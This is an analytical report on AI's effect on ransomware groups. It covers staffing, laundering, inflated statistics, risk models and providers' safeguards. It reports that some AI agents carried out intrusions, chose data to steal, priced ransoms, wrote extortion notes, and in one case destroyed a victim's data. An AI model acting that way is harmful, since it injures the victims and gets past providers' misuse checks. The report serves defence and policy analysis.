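There is very little evidence that AI is used to launder ransoms. Chainalysis mentions its use in breaking into networks and negotiating, but not in laundering, and neither the American charges against AudiA6's alleged operators nor TRM Labs' analysis mentions AI. These omissions are only weak evidence that launderers do not use AI, because tracing coins would not reveal how someone opened an account, and an exchange that accepts a good forgery may never find out.

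Even a large improvement in laundering might add little to the total that victims pay. If AI let a launderer cut the fee from 10% to 5%, the refrigerator maker would still pay $400,000, but the affiliate and core team would together keep $380,000 after laundering instead of $360,000, about 5.6% more.

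## Recruiting, managing and trusting staff

Ransomware groups cannot sue a launderer who keeps their money, or anyone else they depend on. They also have to find these people, pay them and tell them what to do. Conti, Black Basta and The Gentlemen, the three groups whose internal chats leaked, organised this work very differently.

### From a payroll to nine accounts

Conti resembled a medium-sized company. Analyses cited by Ruellan and colleagues found more than 100 people on its payroll and a five-day working week, and Cardiet mentions estimates of up to 350 members. In a message quoted by Gray and colleagues, a manager called mango listed five teams with 81 people in total, including one who had not started yet. They cost $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reports that Conti's units seem to have had strict budgets, though the group occasionally moved money between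 them.

Black Basta's leader, Tramp, had been a manager at Conti. According to Trellix, the new group worked from two offices in Moscow, where staff needed entry passes and had to ask Tramp or tell a supervisor before leaving. CyberScoop's *How ransomware syndicates weaponize corporate-style organization* adds that a call team worked from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m., which covers most of the working day on the US East Coast. Performance reviews influenced wages and each team's share of the ransoms.

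Check Point Research found nine accounts in The Gentlemen's leaked chats, which show no office or payroll. The administrator, zeta88, assigned victims to teams of two or three, who often split the affiliates' 90% share among themselves. If three people had split the $360,000 from the refrigerator maker equally, each would have received $120,000.

| | Conti | Black Basta | The Gentlemen |
|---|---|---|---|
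| Period of the chats | 2020–2022 | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 |
| Known size | More than 100 on a payroll | Unclear | Nine accounts |
| Workplace | Offices and remote work | Two offices in Moscow | Remote, across several time zones |
| Pay | Mainly salaries, with a share for some affiliates | Wages and shares linked to performance | 90% of each ransom to affiliates |
| AI use in the chats | None | Writing, coding and research | Coding, drafting and looking things up |

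The Gentlemen probably involved more people than the nine in the leaked chat rooms. Another leaked file lists at least 13 usernames on the group's server, and only zeta88 appears under exactly the same name in both the file and the rooms, though some of the other usernames may be aliases or accounts for programs. One of the nine, Kunder, wrote about "my people", which Ransom-ISAC takes to mean a separate team. The rooms cover only about 2% of the victims the group has claimed, so either other people handled the rest or these nine discussed them elsewhere.

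### Other reasons for smaller groups

Conti closed its brand and split into smaller groups in mid-2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This was the biggest change, and it came too early to be explained by AI replacing the missing staff.

By then, police and governments had made a large staff and a famous brand a liability. In May 2022 the US offered $10 million for information about Conti's members. Sanctions also reduced income. In Black Basta's chats, Tramp and a colleague recalled that victims had been unable to pay Conti because paying would have meant supporting an enemy country.

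Conti may also have been unusual. Ruellan and colleagues note that most studies describe cybercrime groups as small and loosely organised, and that company-like groups form where criminals have little fear of arrest. If so, The Gentlemen's size is closer to normal and needs no special explanation.

Groups can also reduce the number of people on their payroll by hiring outsiders, but the business still needs those people. Conti seems to have contracted out much of its spamming, and Black Basta used outside malware services, phone operators and spammers.

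Leaks give leaders another reason to keep groups small. Daily Security Review's *Gentlemen Ransomware Group’s Internal Data Leaked Publicly* argues that exposure accelerated the decline of Conti and LockBit, and that every affiliate with access to a group's systems could be the source of the next leak.

AI may still help a small group avoid hiring. Conti-linked advertisements sought web developers and interface designers, whereas zeta88 used AI to build a panel in three days. But the savings on wages would be modest. Mango's five teams, with 81 people, cost about $1.8 million a year, while Chainalysis traced $180 million in ransoms to Conti in 2021. If Conti kept 20% of that, or $36 million, replacing those teams with free software would have saved about 5% of its share. The full wage bill was higher, because Mango managed only part of Conti. AI would make a large difference only if it relieved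 a shortage of people.

### Who is hard to find?

Conti kept looking for more staff and may have had trouble finding enough. In July 2021 mango reported that the group was advertising on several Russian-language crime forums and offering $2,000. It also recruited through ordinary Russian job sites, where it could reach people who had never committed a crime. Managers gave some recruits vague or false descriptions of the work. Employees wondered why they were paid in cryptocurrency and why nobody would tell them the company's name.

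Misleading people in this way let Conti recruit from a much larger labour market, but only for jobs that people can do without knowing their purpose, such as designing a web page, and not for jobs like negotiating a ransom. The jobs that Conti could give to unwitting staff are also among the easiest to give to a language model. AI may therefore mainly replace people whom a gang could already recruit without trusting them.

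Black Basta also had difficulty keeping people. Its members complained about low pay and bad leadership, according to DomainTools' *Hacked Chats & Telecom Takedowns* (2025). Security Affairs quotes experts who say key members left for Cactus and other groups in early 2025 after conflict involving Tramp. An AI assistant could help a replacement understand a departed programmer's code, but it could not bring back the contacts or supply of logins lost when an affiliate leaves.

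Language also limits recruitment. A recruiter for Conti required applicants to speak Russian, and The Gentlemen's internal chats are all in Russian. Members used an online translator for English. Better translation could let such groups hire people from many more countries, but the Russian requirement may also help keep outsiders out. An undercover police officer could use the same translation software as a genuine applicant.

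### Is the boss the bottleneck?

Much of the work in these groups is routine, and someone has to coordinate it. Gray and colleagues concluded that the managers who supervised work, paid salaries and approved expenses appeared to be Conti's most important members. This fits the view of Hughes and colleagues that administration limits many criminal businesses.

The two later groups, Black Basta and The Gentlemen, each depended heavily on one person. Tramp was by far the most active user in Black Basta's chats, according to ChannelE2E, and zeta88 wrote more than half of the messages in The Gentlemen's. German authorities accuse Black Basta's alleged leader of choosing targets, recruiting affiliates, leading negotiations and managing the proceeds (Apostol, 2026, *German Authorities Identify Black Basta Ringleader*). zeta88 did nearly the same jobs and also programmed.

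A person with that many jobs could easily delay everyone else. Coordination in The Gentlemen was harder still because one member, quant, was mostly online when the others were not. An AI system that tracked unfinished tasks and prepared handovers might help. However, the published analyses of the chats describe little use of AI for managing people. A leader may also write constantly because they like to be involved, rather than because the group needs it.

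Tramp's detention in Armenia offers a possible test of whether the group depended on Tramp's decisions. If it did, it should have started fewer attacks from 20 June until 3 July 2024, when Tramp sent no messages, though members could have continued working inside networks they had already entered. New break-ins would be a more useful measure than leak-site posts, which can appear weeks after an attack. But two weeks is a short period, and members may have stopped work because they feared being arrested themselves.

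### Tinker's career

Experienced people can be scarce even when applicants are plentiful. The negotiator known as Tinker worked for one of Conti's teams and later for Black Basta, a Conti offshoot. There Tinker managed call centres and specialised in phishing, according to ReliaQuest. By March 2024 Tinker was also negotiating for BlackSuit, another Conti offshoot. Intel 471's *A look at ‘Tinker,’ Black Basta’s phishing fixer, negotiator* (2025) attributes Black Basta's income of more than $100 million partly to its recruitment of experienced criminals.

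Cardiet and Ransom-ISAC say Tinker's career continued at The Gentlemen, but the evidence for this is weak. Tinker is not one of the nine accounts. The name appears in screenshots that members of The Gentlemen later shared of 2023 conversations from Black Basta's server. The screenshots are good evidence that the two groups were connected, but they don't show that Tinker was the connection.

Tinker's work for several groups suggests that good negotiators are in demand, and that none of those groups needed all of Tinker's time. A group that can share an experienced negotiator may not be limited by its lack of a full-time one.

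Tinker seems to have become more productive by using OpenAI's models to automate the collection of victims' contact details, work that might otherwise have gone to an assistant. But part of Tinker's value came from knowing people. Through a contact at BlackSuit, Tinker learned that Russia's security service, the FSB, was apparently looking for Tramp, and passed on the warning. Such contacts can disappear quickly, and Tinker lost touch with a former Conti boss who had come to suspect Tinker of working for the FSB.

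### One operator and 17 victims

The strongest evidence that AI can replace staff comes from the August 2025 Anthropic report that also described the ransomware seller. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped with reconnaissance and break-ins, chose which data to take, analysed victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it.

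Conti would have divided this work among several teams. The agent also made some of the decisions that a specialist would normally make. A criminal with an agent may now need far fewer colleagues for theft and extortion on this scale.

The case doesn't show how much money the operation made, because Anthropic reported the demands but no payments. Anthropic could also see only what happened through its own service, so it might have missed a partner who supplied logins or collected the money. The operation didn't encrypt victims' files, so nobody had to help victims unlock them.

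Later cases support the technical part of the story better than the business part. The card thief who attacked online shops with AI agents did not need to persuade any victims to pay, and JADEPUFFER's agent lost the encryption key. Affiliates of Aurora, Rhysida, INC and The Gentlemen used agents but still worked with established ransomware services. If AI had replaced everything those services provide, the affiliates would have had little reason to share their ransoms. But a 10% fee is low enough that they might have stayed for fairly small advantages.

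### A reputation for paying

One of those advantages is a reputation for paying people. In April 2026 zeta88 discussed which ransomware services a supplier might join, and considered only The Gentlemen and a rival, DragonForce, worth choosing. zeta88 recommended DragonForce because it paid its affiliates, and had heard complaints only about its software and control panel.

This is one person's opinion, and zeta88 was also promoting The Gentlemen. Still, bad software did not rule DragonForce out. AI can help a group improve a control panel in a few days, but a record of paying affiliates takes time to build, and a single dispute can damage it. Qilin lost a very active team after allegedly withholding $48,000, only 12% of a $400,000 ransom, from the founder of The Gentlemen. According to Ransom-ISAC, the team had apparently planned to leave anyway, so the dispute may only have hastened its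 departure.

Good terms do not guarantee loyalty either. Silent Push's *What Recent Reporting Gets Right About The Gentlemen RaaS* describes one affiliate the company tracked across four services (LockBit, Black Basta, Qilin and The Gentlemen) over nearly three years. Such affiliates can take their skills to whichever service treats them best. They might use AI to depend less on any service, which would weaken the core teams without necessarily increasing the number of attacks.

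Ransomware groups would probably earn more if trust were easier to establish, since they could accept more affiliates and spend less time checking them. The Gentlemen seem to have kept newcomers apart from trusted members, which suggests that they saw a risk in growing. Yet they named 412 victims within about eight months of their first public post, so a lack of trust did not stop them from growing quickly. Their founders' experience and the 90% share they offered may have persuaded affiliates to accept the risk of joining. A beginner with an AI agent could easily offer the same share but could not copy the founders' experience.

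### Fewer possible informants

Even if AI adds little to a group's monthly income, it could help the group survive longer by reducing the number of people who know about it and could inform on it for a $10 million reward. Suppose each member independently has a 2% chance of becoming an informant in a given year. The chance of at least one informant that year is about 87% in a group of 100, but only 17% in a group of nine. The 2% is invented, and real members influence each other, but a smaller group is clearly less likely to include an informant.

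Members of these groups worry about exposure. After returning from Armenia, Tramp told a colleague that the case file contained the pseudonyms of all Black Basta's members, and the colleague cancelled a trip to Kaliningrad, Computer Weekly reports. In February 2026, zeta88 wrote about what to do if there were "rats" on board again, which implies that the group had suspected an insider before.

Replacing people with AI creates other evidence, though. Anthropic could study the lone extortionist because the work passed through its service, and researchers learned about the Aurora and Rhysida affiliates from files left on open servers. Running an open-weight model privately would keep the work off a provider's service, but criminals could still leave files exposed. The break-in that exposed The Gentlemen's chats could have happened to a group of any size.

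A small group can also keep fewer secrets from its own members. One of Conti's unwitting web designers might have known little more to tell the police than a manager's nickname. Any of the nine people in The Gentlemen's chats could probably identify current victims, describe who does what and explain how the money is divided.

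## Whether AI has raised total criminal output

Time saved at individual stages of an attack doesn't show whether ransomware as a whole has grown. An affiliate who saves a week with AI may attack another company, pursue the same victims as other groups, or work less.

Growth in criminal output could mean more attacks, more money for criminals or more damage to victims, and one can rise while another falls. Sophos' *ランサムウェアの現状 2026 年版* (2026), the Japanese edition of the company's yearly survey report, reports a median ransom payment of $769,000, down from $1 million a year earlier. Over the same period, the average cost of recovering from an attack, excluding any ransom, rose 11% to about $1.7 million.

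### What criminals write on forums

Hughes and colleagues searched their collection of underground posts for words such as "AI" and the names of popular chatbots. They kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely. They drew 600 of the 3,203 at random, half of them spread across topics that a statistical model had found. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI.

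The threads the language model picked were longer and more detailed, but the researchers warn that these threads alone would have been "wholly misleading" about what people on the forums do. The model had put 97% of all threads in its "other" category. Reports from security companies and AI providers have a similar problem, because they describe attacks chosen for involving AI. These cases are good evidence of what attackers can do, but not of how often they do it.

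Hughes and colleagues compared the posts with two hypothetical futures. In the more dramatic one, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex after a Japanese animated series, AI agents do the work of a criminal gang as a packaged service that one person can buy and mostly leave running. Criminals would then compete harder for infected machines, hosting and ways to take payment, so those would become the new bottlenecks. In the milder future, Vibercrime, people gradually adopt chatbots for coding and administration. Experienced criminals get somewhat more done and beginners sell poor software they do not understand, but the business stays organised much as before.

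Up to the end of 2025, the researchers thought that even Vibercrime might overstate the change. They found almost no discussion of using agents to run cybercrime logistics, and no market for AI services that manage servers or cash out proceeds. The researchers would have expected guides and resellers by then, based on how these communities had behaved before.

AI had caught on mainly in schemes that already relied on automation, such as junk websites, mass-produced e-books and some romance scams. More activity in these schemes did not necessarily mean more income. People who run junk websites for advertising money complained that their revenue was falling, partly because the public was asking chatbots instead of using search engines. Some responded by using AI to produce even more pages.

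The researchers acknowledge that successful users may keep quiet, but argue that real gains would have left more traces, since anyone who could demonstrate them would win customers and status. This argument is convincing for people who sell tools on forums, but less so for organised ransomware groups, which the study leaves out. An affiliate who keeps 90% of each ransom has no reason to train competitors. Black Basta's leader shared ChatGPT accounts with staff in private chats, which a study of forums would miss.

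The data also end before any of the 2026 agent cases. The study is therefore good evidence that AI had not transformed everyday cybercrime by late 2025, but it does not cover what a few well-organised groups have done since.

### Estimates from risk models

Murray and colleagues estimated how much harm AI should add, given what models can do. For each of nine types of attack, they first used past cases and reports about criminal groups to estimate the yearly harm when attackers make little or no use of AI. An expert in the relevant field checked each baseline.

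To link AI models' abilities to crime, they then used Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of security tasks for testing AI models. They asked experts to suppose that attackers had a model able to solve tasks of a given difficulty. The experts gave a range for how this would change each of the four factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage). A computer simulation repeatedly drew values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly harm.

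Nine cybersecurity specialists did this for one type of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To cover more types, Murray and colleagues had language models simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The AI available at the time raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose significantly further for a future model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Neither weaker nor stronger attackers consistently gained more, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

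Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Their human experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and attempts, and disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts often predicted much smaller increases in these quantities than the humans did. The model also multiplies its factors, so errors compound. If the estimates for attackers, attempts, success and damage are each 20% too high, the total is more than twice what it should be.

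The model also leaves out hiring affiliates and laundering money, because its attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, which does not cover them. If either one limits a ransomware group, better hacking could raise the model's estimate without raising the group's income.

Models have improved much since Murray and colleagues made their estimates in 2025, and agents have now done skilled work inside real companies' networks. The estimates for a model that solves every task may therefore be closer to the present than those for the AI available in 2025. But a higher benchmark score does not make the experts' judgements about criminals more accurate. The results are best read as a structured account of what informed people expected, and they cannot confirm that criminal output has risen.

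### The 84% and 80% figures

The most widely repeated numbers are shares of attacks that supposedly involved AI. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) presents the figure as a share of attacks in its headline, but its first sentence says that 84% of surveyed victims had experienced an attack in which criminals exploited AI. The figure comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), whose web page also presents it as a share of attacks.

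The difference matters because 69% of the organisations surveyed had been hit more than once within a year, according to *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026). The survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations with at least one successful ransomware attack. Suppose ten companies each suffer three attacks, and eight of them see AI in one of the three. AI then affected 80% of the victims but only 27% of the attacks.

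Semperis counts attacks that "weaponized AI in some way", which is very broad. In the same survey, 40% of respondents reported an "AI-based" attack and 44% said attackers had exploited the organisation's own AI agents or systems. These figures add up to exactly 84%, the headline number. That may be a coincidence, but if Semperis combined the two, more than half of the total reflects attacks on victims' AI systems rather than criminals using AI to get more work done.

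Victims are also unlikely to know whether criminals used AI. In the Dutch police reports, victims usually could not say when their data had been stolen, let alone whether a person or a chatbot had written the email that led to the theft.

Proofpoint (2026), another security company, reports that 65% of organisations affected by ransomware said AI had made the attack more effective. That is even harder to judge, because the organisations would need to know how the same attack would have gone without AI. Proofpoint stresses AI's role in phishing, impersonation and the theft of logins, but only 34% of the attacks began with phishing or other deceptive emails. If each organisation described one attack, at least 31% of the organisations credited AI in an attack that began another way. Some of those attacks may have involved fake phone calls or stolen passwords, while others may simply have seemed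 fast or polished.

IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* reports a much lower share, a little over 20%. That figure covers malicious breaches of all kinds and only one country, so it can't be used to confirm or refute the 84%.

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, wrote that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Of the 2,811 attacks in their data, they attributed 2,272 (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" groups. Two of the four authors worked on cybersecurity at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked at the company Safe Security.

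The attacks by the eight groups in the paper's table add up to exactly this number, 2,272, which means the researchers labelled a group as AI-enabled and then counted all of its attacks. LockBit alone accounted for 815 attacks, or 29% of the whole data set.

The evidence for the labels is thin. For LockBit, RansomHub, BlackCat and Black Basta, the table cites general US government overviews of the groups. Judging by its title, the source for Akira predicted AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper covers. Only the source for FunkSec describes the group's ransomware as AI-powered in its title, and FunkSec accounted for 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although these 2017 outbreaks spread automatically without AI.

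Some of the labels may still have been right. Black Basta's leaked chats show that the group used ChatGPT. But a developer asking a chatbot to fix a crashing program does not make all of the group's attacks AI-driven.

MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after widespread criticism from security experts, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that MIT announced a revised version. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes one of the critics, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that the companies called in after attacks still trace most break-ins to stolen logins and unpatched devices, and that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing".

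Beaumont was right about the paper, but how attackers get in does not reliably show whether they use AI. The Rhysida affiliate relied on leaked passwords and unpatched software, and used an AI agent throughout. An investigator who recorded only the point of entry would have classified those attacks as traditional.

Even a perfect measurement of the share of attacks that involve AI would not show whether AI has raised total criminal output. If every group used a chatbot to write its ransom notes, AI would be involved in every attack, but the number of attacks could stay the same. Growth in AI-enabled attacks would not show this either. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year. Some of the increase may be additional attacks, and some may come from groups that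 would have attacked anyway but have started using AI.

### More victims, but not more money

The number of victims on leak sites has grown as AI has improved, but some of that growth could come from more victims refusing to pay. In Coveware's cases, the share who paid fell from 26% to 19% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which raises refusals from 740 to 810 per 1,000 attacks. If groups post everyone who refuses, that change would lengthen their lists by more than 9% with no increase in attacks. Coveware's clients are not typical of all victims, so the real effect could be larger or smaller, but it could explain a good part of a 15% rise.

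Starting a ransomware group has also become easier for reasons unrelated to AI. According to Security Boulevard's *AI and RaaS Alter Threat Landscape, New Ransomware Groups Grow by 30%* (2026), "white label" ransomware services let criminals quickly launch their own brand using someone else's software. The article also discusses attackers' growing use of AI. Because both are spreading at once, we cannot tell from the 30% rise in its title how much either contributed. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026), which summarises a security company's work on more than 800 incidents in 2025, also describes ransomware as expanding and fragmenting. When a large group splits into five small ones, the number of brands rises even if the same people carry out the same attacks.

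To separate AI's effect from these other causes, researchers would need to compare groups that use AI with similar groups that do not. That is difficult because the same models became available to almost everyone at about the same time. Comparing countries by language might partly help. If AI-written messages had greatly increased the number of attacks, the number of victims should have grown fastest in countries whose languages attackers used to write badly. But a few new affiliates who speak those languages could produce the same pattern.

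Payments are a better measure of what criminals gain, and they have not risen. DuoCircle, an email security company, cites Chainalysis as reporting that ransom payments fell 35% in 2024, to $813 million, even as attacks increased. Chainalysis later raised its 2024 figure, which would make the fall about 29% if the 2023 total is unchanged. Its estimate for 2025 is still about a third below the 2023 total implied by the original figures.

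Criminals widely adopted AI over those two years. Either AI added little to total ransom payments, or better backups, police action and victims' refusals to pay reduced payments by more than AI increased them. The payment data do not show which explanation is correct, but they are evidence against any claim that AI had greatly enriched ransomware groups by the end of 2025. No comparable total is available yet for 2026.

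### Do criminals innovate only when profits fall?

In a RUSI commentary, Lyne and MacColl suggest why so little has changed. They assume that criminals want profit and have no interest in new technology for its own sake. Because so many organisations are badly protected, criminals can almost always find another victim for a method that works, while developing a new method takes time and may fail. They therefore innovate when doing so will increase their profits or restore profits that better defences have cut. Ransomware still makes money, so Lyne and MacColl expect groups to add AI gradually to what they already do.

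Most of their historical examples support this. Ransomware grew rapidly in the late 2010s when criminals started targeting organisations instead of individuals, tailored their demands to each victim, divided the work and built recognisable brands. None of these changes needed a technical breakthrough.

But RUSI's list of causes also includes cryptocurrency, which gave criminals a cheap and reliable way to collect large ransoms. That looks more like a new technology creating an opportunity than a response to falling profits. AI could create a similar opportunity if it removed an equally serious obstacle.

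The argument also holds if profits have not fallen. Criminals who expect a new method to increase their profits have a reason to adopt it even when business is good, especially if it is cheap to try. The card thief who attacked online shops with agents spent about $25 per target. At that price, a group can experiment without changing its business or waiting for a crisis.

The premise that existing methods still pay well is also weakening. In Semperis' surveys, the share of victims who paid fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. Most other companies report lower shares but also a decline. Total ransom payments have not grown, and more brands now share them. By Lyne and MacColl's argument, groups now have more reason to innovate than a few years ago.

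They may not choose AI, however. Pogorelec reports that 37% of the organisations in the Semperis survey said attackers had threatened employees' relatives or friends, and 23% reported swatting, in which someone makes a false emergency call to send police to a person's location. These tactics require no AI, and they fit RUSI's view that criminals mostly change their business methods rather than their technology.

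### The forecast for 2027

Bob McArdle agrees with Lyne and MacColl about the recent past. In the November 2026 talk that Coker describes, McArdle called ransomware "pretty stagnant and boring" over the past couple of years. But he expects AI to transform it in 2027. He forecasts cheaper access, a growing trade in stolen data, and attacks that run at machine speed once the attacker is inside. He also expects groups to start threatening to tamper with the AI systems that companies connect to their central data stores.

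McArdle also expects the largest groups to take over smaller ones for their technology or affiliates. This prediction doesn't fit well with the idea that AI makes attacks easy. If agents could replace affiliates, a large group would gain little by acquiring another group's affiliates. The prediction makes more sense if capable, trusted people stay scarce even after AI makes the technical work easier.

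The cases reported since September 2026 are evidence against part of the RUSI argument. Lyne and MacColl saw limited evidence that ransomware groups were successfully using AI to overcome the limits on their operations, and doubted that agents would spread widely unless existing methods became much less profitable. Researchers have since found affiliates of Aurora, Rhysida, INC and The Gentlemen using agents, and Bitdefender infers that a 3AM affiliate did too. Five services in about three months is a small number, but too many to treat the use of agents as a novelty.

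Lyne and MacColl still look right about the ransomware business. These affiliates still worked with established services and relied on extortion, and nobody has shown that agents helped them collect more in ransoms.

It is also unclear how common such attacks are. Baciu calls the 3AM attack the first of its kind that the company had investigated, and that was in November 2026. Agents may still have been rare then, or investigators may have missed earlier cases.

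In the latest Sophos survey, attackers got in through a software flaw in 18% of cases, down 14 percentage points from a year before. That decline would have to reverse for McArdle's forecast that attackers will compromise every vulnerable system to come true. Malicious email and phishing together made up half of cases. AI may have helped to write some of those emails, but there is no sign in the survey that automated exploitation was taking over. The survey came too early to reflect the cases of autumn 2026, so it provides a baseline for judging the forecast but does not refute it.

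The number of new groups was already growing, so a further rise in 2027 would not be enough to prove McArdle right. Another record on the leak sites would not be enough either. A rise in total payments would mean more, particularly if the share of victims who paid and the average payment stayed about the same, because the extra money would then have to come from more attacks. For AI to be the likely cause, the increase should also be much larger among affiliates who use agents than among equally experienced affiliates who do not.

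## Where safeguards against misuse should focus

A safeguard is a measure by an AI provider to prevent or detect misuse, such as a refusal, account monitoring or restricted access. Providers can't examine every request with the same care, and many honest people ask for the same things as criminals. Four tests can help a provider decide which stages of a ransomware operation deserve the most attention:

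1. The stage limits the group's output.
2. AI makes the stage easier.
3. The provider can recognise the misuse without blocking much legitimate work.
4. Attackers have no ready substitute for the AI they would lose.

A safeguard that fails one test badly may achieve almost nothing, even if it passes the others. Suppose AI agents let the invented group complete 15 attacks a month instead of ten, and a provider stops half of this use. The group loses 2.5 attacks a month, but if it makes up 60% of that loss with another model, the safeguard prevents only one. That attack would have earned the group $80,000 on average if one victim in five pays $400,000. If the agents had helped with a stage that already had spare capacity, they would have added no attacks for the safeguard to prevent.

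The tests cover only ransomware as a business. JADEPUFFER's agent destroyed data that no payment could have restored, and a provider has good reason to prevent such destruction even if nobody profits from it.

### Applying the tests

In this table, a "yes" always counts in favour of a safeguard.

| Stage | Limits output? | AI eases it? | Misuse recognisable? | No ready substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
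| Getting into victims' networks | Usually no, but perhaps for chosen victims | Partly | Partly, since defenders do similar work | No, attackers can buy logins or use known flaws |
| Working inside a network | Probably, for some groups | Yes | Partly, and best over a whole session | Partly, since skilled people seem scarce |
| Writing and maintaining the software | Rarely, and then briefly | Yes | Yes for ransomware, rarely for control panels | No, attackers can use leaked code or join a service |
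| Negotiating and making use of stolen data | Partly, since most victims refuse to pay | Little evidence | Rarely | Partly, since older tools do some of the work |
| Collecting and laundering the ransom | Probably not, for established groups | Very little evidence | Yes for forged documents, rarely for bookkeeping | No, launderers already manage without it |
| Recruiting, managing and trusting staff | Perhaps | Routine work, but not trust | Rarely | Partly, since groups can hire outsiders |

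Work inside networks comes closest to passing all four tests. The evidence is weakest for the first test, because the high shares that ransomware services pay experienced affiliates suggest these affiliates are scarce but don't prove it. If the limit is actually later in the attack, blocking AI agents here would mostly make the criminals' work take longer. But attackers also copy and encrypt the victim's data at this stage, so a provider that focused on it by mistake would still prevent some harm.

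Whether getting into networks limits a group depends on the victim. A group that will attack anyone has many possible targets, while one that wants a particular well-defended company may need to find a new flaw. Blocking all AI help with finding flaws would hinder that second group, but it would also stop the company's own staff from using AI to find the flaw first.

Negotiation could become a higher priority for safeguards. If AI analysis of stolen files persuaded more victims to pay, it would directly raise ransomware groups' income, and AI providers would find this use very hard to recognise. So far there is one published case of a group using such analysis in negotiations, and there is no evidence that the victim paid.

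### Refusals, monitoring and bans

The simplest safeguard is a model that refuses to help with attacks. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal login details, and runs automated monitors for suspicious activity. The company says these measures may also affect developers and security professionals while it adjusts them.

Writing ransomware is the stage that providers can recognise most easily, because few honest people need a program that locks a company's files and demands money, but it rarely limits established groups. Refusing to write it is still worthwhile because this affects honest users so little, and the forum posts that Hughes and colleagues studied suggest that such guardrails hinder some criminals. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the company also blocks some mass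 data theft on its most capable models. Data theft is closer than writing ransomware to the work that may limit these groups.

Account monitoring can reveal a pattern across requests that refusals handle individually. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found the 832 accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues. These accounts were only some of those the company banned for malicious cyber activity that year, and nobody knows how many it missed.

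Bans can also come late. The lone extortionist of 2025 had targeted at least 17 organisations by the time Anthropic banned the accounts. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) reports that Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that separates suspicious activity from ordinary use, specifically for this kind of operation. The classifier may protect later victims.

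Monitoring may have to catch misuse within hours, because a ban the next morning can come too late. In one of the data thefts in Anthropic's September 2026 report, an attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Warning the victim might still have been worthwhile. Some ransomware affiliates take days to finish an attack, so a company that learns of the intruder on the second day could save its files even if it has already lost some data. Anthropic contacted victims, authorities and other companies about these data thieves, who apparently belonged to a collective called ShinyHunters.

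Providers also publish threat reports, which let other companies look for the same behaviour on their own services. This helps because each provider sees only part of what a criminal does. Criminals can also read these reports and learn what the provider noticed, so it may be better to share the most useful details privately.

### Access for security professionals

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Attackers can describe an intrusion as authorised testing, and a model often cannot check whether they have permission.

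Verified access focuses on checking who is making a request rather than the request itself. OpenAI started such a programme in early 2026 and added more levels in April. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that users at the highest level could get a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that earlier models sometimes refused questions that both defenders and attackers might ask. If those partners have less restricted access, the company can keep stricter rules for everyone else.

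OpenAI has since limited a whole model in this way. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber was at first available only to a small number of approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. This should make an agent less likely to enter someone else's network by mistake. But it helps little if a criminal sets the scope, so the safeguard still depends on checking customers well.

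Strict checks can also keep out legitimate users who need help with their defences. A large security company can easily prove what it does, but the only IT administrator at a small hospital may find that harder.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he wrote that the existing classifiers were not good enough for more powerful models. The article confuses this pause with a separate decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay of at least six weeks applies to training the next model.

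Anthropic kept its newest models from the general public because it did not think it could recognise misuse of them well enough. This pause is an unusually frank admission about the third test. It requires no judgement about individual users, but it also makes honest customers wait.

The pause also leaves existing models in use. Every hacking case in Anthropic's September report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and none involved the more powerful Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce the ability of Fable and Mythos to do harmful cyber work, which may explain the difference, but fewer criminals may have had access to them, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Criminals were already using models that the pause does not affect to steal data from large companies.

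### Watching a whole agent session

Some traditional warning signs have become less useful. Security teams often judge attackers by how many techniques they use, but an AI model can supply techniques that its user doesn't understand. Among Anthropic's banned accounts, the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. The risk was also the same whether someone used a chat window or a coding agent.

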